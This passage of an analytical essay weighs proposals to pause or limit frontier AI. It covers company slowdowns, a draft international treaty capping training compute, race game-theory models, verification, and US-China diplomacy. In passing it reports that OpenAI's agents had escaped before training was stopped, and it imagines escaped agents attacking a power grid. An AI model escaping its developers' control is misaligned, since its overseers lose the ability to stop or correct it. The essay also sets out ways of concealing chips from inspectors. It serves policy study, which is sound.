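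The companies' sacrifices are better evidence of the weight they give to warnings than their written statements are. OpenAI stopped training its best models twice and accepted using about 20% more computing power for the models it monitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also thanks it for publishing its loss figures "at a real cost to itself", since they show rivals how far along it is. Some of these sacrifices may have been smaller than they looked. By September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so it could put any chips freed by a pause to other uses. However, the same shortage makes the extra monitoring a larger sacrifice. OpenAI also stopped only after its agents had escaped, when continuing would have hurt the company too.

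Anthropic's own sacrifices are modest. Its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to impose. A company acting alone bears all the loss, so it can reasonably do less than it would accept under a rule that applied to everyone. But the gap makes Anthropic's conduct only weak evidence of how it would behave under a strict law.

Amodei defends acting alone with what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates cite whatever Anthropic wants to hear. His deeper objection is that Anthropic could slow down more than it has and keep much of its influence. Amodei admits that being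 ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still set an example from second place, if less effectively.

### Critics who want more

Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best current practice "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, though he accepts that careful work can handle most of the dangers of today's systems. He criticizes Amodei for asserting, with little argument, that the same approach will make the risks of far more capable systems "very small".

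Lifland objects to the same phrase. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a domestic slowdown cannot be enough and the United States needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and would resume it, slowly, only if negotiations failed.

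This is a disagreement about facts. If alignment mostly needs competent engineering and another year or two, as Amodei believes, a modest slowdown among American companies might be enough, but if it needs a decade, the 60-day wait that Anthropic proposes would make almost no difference. Nobody has good evidence about how long alignment will take, which is a reason to prefer rules that an agency can tighten without starting again. Amodei's waiting period is such a rule, and OpenAI's successive limits could be too.

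Lifland also supports the weaker measures, including Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. He values the 14-day wait partly as practice, which seems right, because a company that has already built the tools to keep a new model out of its own research for two weeks can extend the wait to three months much faster than one that has never tried.

### The response in Washington

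By the time the White House issued its accord, Trump had already rejected a slowdown twice in September. Backing outside evaluators is compatible with refusing to slow down, because evaluators only observe. The president still did not support the proposals that would delay the industry.

That summer's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that officials could hold back a particular model, but limiting the pace of research in general would be harder. A reader noted in a comment on the AI Futures Project's website that no federal statute mentions frontier training runs, compute allocation or limits on capability. A president who changed his mind would probably have to interpret an emergency law broadly, and the Supreme Court has already refused to accept one of the most likely candidates as a basis for peacetime tariffs. Agreements among the companies are also risky without government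 involvement, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

The public seems more willing than the president to slow AI development. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible. Large majorities in both parties supported keeping the rules. Most AI researchers in the survey published in November 2026 also favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The Gallup question was fairly easy to agree with, though, because it left out the risks of falling behind China and of a drop in share prices, which opponents of an actual bill would raise.

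In early December 2026, Amodei's proposed law was still an outline. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November and were to take control in January, and Lotz describes growing calls for restrictions. Trump could veto any bill, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house. The measures closest to a vote were export controls on advanced chips, which Congress was considering for its annual defence bill. Amodei supports three such bills, which would slow AI development in China without restricting its pace at American companies.

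Congress also has to decide what happens to state laws, which so far contain most of the rules on AI safety. Some politicians want a federal law to replace them. In June Anthropic was willing to accept this if the federal rules were at least as strict. By November Amodei wanted a federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. If Congress does nothing, the states can still require reports and audits from companies that do business there. They would find it much harder to enforce a nationwide waiting period or compute cap, since a company can move its research to a state without one.

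## A treaty to halt superintelligence, and the logic of races

An American law on waiting periods or compute caps would leave developers in other countries free to continue. People who want to stop superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, therefore need an international agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had organised the 2023 pause letter, called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson.

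This demand set a condition for ending the ban, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for an arbitrary six-month pause. It is vaguer about how capable a system must be before the ban applies. A developer could improve its models for years and truthfully say each time that the latest one is not superintelligent. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress, but each bill would apply in only one country.

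*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites an FLI poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. It also quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed out that the head of China's Alibaba had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. That is a good objection to a ban in the United States alone. Whether it also works against a treaty depends on whether China would sign and whether anyone could tell if it cheated.

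### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed plan for such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Nate Soares works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of its executive council and could admit other powerful states later.

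The central rule limits how many arithmetical operations a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No restriction |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would have prohibited it. People could keep using existing models.

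Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so new chips are fairly easy to follow from the factory. To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, spying, tips from whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need two years to reach the banned level but only about a week to reach the lower threshold, so the approval rule for medium-sized runs would depend partly on developers' honesty.

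Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first this would probably require people on site. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do much of this checking. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe several such devices, including chips with a built-in cap on operations and chips that need a licence to keep working. They admit that some of these are not ready to use.

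The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, and check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list. Narrow applications, such as self-driving cars, would be exempt.

States that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means. Scher and colleagues do not specify these means, which presumably include sabotage and, as a last resort, force. Such threats might work against a small country but would be extremely dangerous against a nuclear power. Nobody could credibly use them against the United States or China, so the treaty would last only as long as both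 wanted it.

### Why its authors want decades

Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last as long as it takes to solve alignment, possibly decades. They concede that five years might reduce the risk substantially. But nobody knows how hard the problem is, and a long agreement can end early if the work goes well. Governments would also need time to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. They would want to see alignment researchers succeed for years before lifting the restrictions.

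Some AI companies hope to shorten this by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think that might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. An AI too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the problem, and a stronger one might not be trustworthy enough to help.

They oppose waiting until the danger is more obvious, because inspection is easier before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once a model is dangerous or can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors must control how people use it as well as watch training runs. Anthropic's model was already writing most of the company's code by May 2026, so a treaty signed now would probably need some of the more invasive controls that the 2025 draft was meant to avoid.

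### How a race leads to corner-cutting

Whether governments would sign depends on what they expect their rivals to do. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an influential model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first superintelligence. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its skill minus *s*, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

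A team gets 1 for a safe win and 0 for a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that there are *n* teams and that none of them knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *δ* raises its chance of winning by *δ*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains *δse*/*μ*. The cut makes a disaster more likely only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the cost is *δ*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

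*s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and complete enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams hate each other only half as much, they choose complete safety.

More surprisingly, the danger grows when the teams know how strong everyone is. The leader then keeps its safety level down to *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead in skill over the second team, because at any higher level the second team would find it worthwhile to cut enough corners to overtake. The average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so under complete enmity the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% with two teams, and from 80% to 83% with five. A team with a large lead can be careful, but close races are common, and the teams in them know the race is close.

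This result is awkward for people who want AI companies to publish how advanced their models are, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in late 2026, but it seems less of a problem for a treaty. In the model, teams can't make binding promises, so they can use information about their rivals only to race better. Treaty inspectors would also report which countries were keeping the rules, and a country that knows others are complying has a reason to comply too.

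### When stopping becomes a stable choice

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a complete enemy. A government that thought superintelligence might kill its whole population would disagree with that assumption, and the disagreement changes what it should do.

In this example, two equally strong states each value a safe win at 100, a safe win by the rival at 0, and a disaster, which hits both, at −300. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time. A state that wins by racing causes a disaster with some probability, while a state that pauses develops AI safely later. The table gives the average result for the first state.

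| First state | Second state | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Races | Pauses | 64 | 16 | −16 |
| Pauses | Races | 8 | −28 | −52 |
| Races | Races | 32.5 | −20 | −55 |

For example, a state that races alone at a 5% risk wins 80% of the time. Each win is worth 95 − 15 = 80 on average, so the state's expected payoff is 0.8 × 80 = 64.

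At 5%, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 64 instead of 50 if the rival pauses, and 32.5 instead of 8 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 32.5 each, although both would prefer the 50 from a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is what people usually have in mind when they say a race is inevitable.

At 20%, a state should still race if its rival does, because −20 is slightly better than −28. But if the rival pauses, pausing gives 50 and racing only 16. A joint race and a joint pause are now both stable, because neither state gains by being the only one to switch. At 30%, pausing is better even if the rival races.

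On the same figures, a state facing a 10% risk should pause only if it is more than about 90% sure that its rival will too. At 20%, it needs to be only 19% sure. Inspections can therefore help most when leaders think the danger is moderate. Leaders who put it at 5% would cheat even on a rival they trusted completely, and those who put it at 30% would stop without any inspections.

### The argument from self-interest

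Roussel and colleagues use a more general version of this game to argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. Racing carries a 15% chance of disaster if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. They then vary four things:

- how far one state is ahead of the other;
- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of losing control, *C*, compared with the value of a safe win;
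- the uncertainty *σ* about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take.

For two equal states, pausing is the best answer to a rival's pause if *C* is at least

(*W* ÷ 0.3) × (1 − exp(−0.15 ÷ *σ*)) − 1.

If the winner takes everything and *σ* is 0.1, this comes to about 1.6, so a joint pause is stable only if a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state should pause while its rival races only if a disaster is at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those two figures, a joint race and a joint pause are both stable. Either lowering *W* to 0.7 or raising *σ* to 0.2 reduces the first figure to about 0.8. Sharing the benefits of AI, or doubt about whether the race can be won at all, could therefore make a moratorium easier to agree on.

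The state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. It would agree to pause alongside its rival at any value of *C*, since it expects to win anyway. The weaker state would join the pause only if *C* were above about 3.6, because a gamble is its best chance of catching up. The United States is ahead, so on this model an offer to China would have to include something beyond a joint halt, such as a share in whatever people eventually build.

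The result depends on the generous assumptions that pausing removes all of the risk, each state makes a single decision, and its leaders pursue the long-term interest of the whole country. It also depends on how bad those leaders think a disaster would be. To show that concern is rising, Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order and the founding of AI safety institutes. But Donald Trump has since revoked the order, so these examples are better evidence about experts and voters than about the people who would have to sign a treaty. Two of the seven authors work for FLI, though the mathematics is easy to check.

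### Cheating and secret projects

According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, probably no one could verify a pause. Nuclear weapons need large sites such as missile silos, but a company can train a model inside a private data centre, and outsiders can hardly see a new algorithm. The American military also announced in May 2026 that eight technology companies would put AI on its classified networks, which it would not want foreign inspectors to examine.

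Scher and colleagues answer that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. This makes a frontier project hard to hide, but their limit is far below the frontier. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would exceed it in about 28 hours. The chips would cost a little over $300 million and use roughly as much electricity as 10,000 American homes. A government could conceal a cluster of that size without much trouble.

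This is why Scher and colleagues insist on finding the chips that already exist. New chips will soon far outnumber them, but that does not help much, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, not a share of the world's supply. Voluntary registration would leave each country suspecting that the other had kept some back. Even thorough inspectors would probably miss a few thousand chips, so the treaty would make a secret project smaller and slower without ruling it out. Observers of the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 could at least detect a violation as soon as a bomb went off.

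Inspections also risk exposing industrial and military secrets. A country that thought the danger from superintelligence was slight would have little reason to accept that risk, and the payoff table suggests it would want to race anyway.

### Better algorithms

Better methods would weaken the treaty's limit on training, as they would a domestic compute cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year, which would be a factor of 243 over five years. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of improvement by itself.

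Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly lower the limit. If a model reached a known level of ability with less computing power than before, the panel would know the limit was too loose. But the panel would notice such an improvement only after somebody had made it, and would not learn of one that a developer kept secret.

The ban on research is the most intrusive part of the draft treaty and probably the weakest. Scher and colleagues think it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview. This argument was more convincing in 2025. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September 2026 at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. A government could use such agents with a small, loyal staff,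 leaving few people to interview. Inspectors would also have to look at what existing models were doing.

### Concentrated power

The treaty would put AI chips in central facilities and have officials track researchers, powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

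The comparison is fair only if such a thing is likely to happen soon. People who expect AI to spread slowly through many competing companies would be accepting surveillance to prevent a dictatorship they don't think is coming. The draft could also become more intrusive over time. Monitoring large data centres affects few people, but if the research ban failed and the limits had to keep falling, Max Hodak's warning of "an exhaustive surveillance state" would seem much less exaggerated.

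### How a halt could end

Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium might become permanent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for a solution in earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment. None of them had a test for whether its purpose had been achieved, though most set out how a country could leave.

Finke judges possible conditions for ending a halt by whether they track the danger, whether everyone can see they have been met, whether they leave countries enough freedom, and whether they have worked before. No condition does well on all four. A fixed date is clear but has nothing to do with safety, and companies could spend the time preparing to race again. An absence of accidents is easier to check than progress in alignment, but accidents with today's models reveal little about stronger ones, and somebody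 could cause one deliberately to prolong the halt. A council of experts could track the danger better, but governments might not accept its judgement.

Finke proposes postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the halt for two years or end it. The limit on computing power would rise in steps, which would also help limit the overhang that critics of the 2023 letter feared.

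A member could also leave early, with four months' notice, if something extraordinary happened. Finke's example is a country outside the agreement suddenly obtaining enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has also taken four months. But exit clauses have a mixed history. North Korea used one to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

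Finke's plan deals well with the fear of an endless halt, but a country that wanted to resume could refuse to agree on anything for five years and then oppose an extension. Scher and colleagues would keep the ban until there was good evidence of safety, so the burden of proof would be on those who wanted to resume. Finke's plan is much more likely to attract signatures, though, and a decades-long treaty would protect no one if no country signed it. Five years would also be far longer than any delay AI companies have proposed.

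### The argument from China

Supporters of a treaty accept much of what Pethokoukis says about one country pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The claim that *any* American slowdown gives China the lead is much less plausible. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced for its next training run, would use up about a fifth of that even if the whole country joined in and China did not slow down. The argument is strong against a long halt by one country and weak against a short one, and it does not apply to a treaty that China complies with.

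It is much harder to say whether China would keep a treaty. Xi Jinping said during his September 2026 visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes him urging safeguards while Trump resisted them. So Americans are not the only ones who worry about control. But Xi's words would not oblige any Chinese company to stop training, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the country ahead to be careful.

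Leading AI figures from both countries signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The analysts at Fudan University are more sceptical of a pause. Like some American critics, they suspect Anthropic's motives. They also argue that no agreement could cover all the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups working on AI, and that models would go through several generations while diplomats were still negotiating.

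The second point is stronger. Few of those thousands of groups can afford a frontier training run, so a treaty could leave most of them alone at first. Rapid progress does make a treaty harder, and it is a reason to choose broad rules that officials can adjust over detailed ones that take years to negotiate. China's policy of giving AI models away is another problem, because nobody can recall a model once people everywhere have copied it.

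### Where diplomacy stands

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They began a new series shortly before Xi's visit, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Economic officials had also discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. After the visit, the two governments announced a hotline for AI incidents and further talks in November.

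*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI, but Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so neither government was singling out the technology that FLI wants to ban.

The hotline could still be useful. If escaped AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power network, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the US government was not attacking. Washington and Moscow agreed on their own hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But they had been negotiating over tests for five years by then, whereas the United States and China have not begun to negotiate limits on training.

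On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would give inspectors a starting point. However, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

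Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China just before the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the only guardrail Bessent described afterwards was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

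Britain wants something broader, a single set of global standards on frontier AI. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that the country could be an "honest broker" for such standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact.

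On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that countries must urgently agree to keep humans in control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). The day before, the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute had written to him that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend, Faisal reported.

The compact would call for people to be able to intervene in what AI systems do, for countries to report incidents, and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These requests are modest compared with a ban on large training runs. But Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their treaty in stages, starting with openness and trust-building measures, and the compact would be a reasonable first stage if the United States and China both joined.
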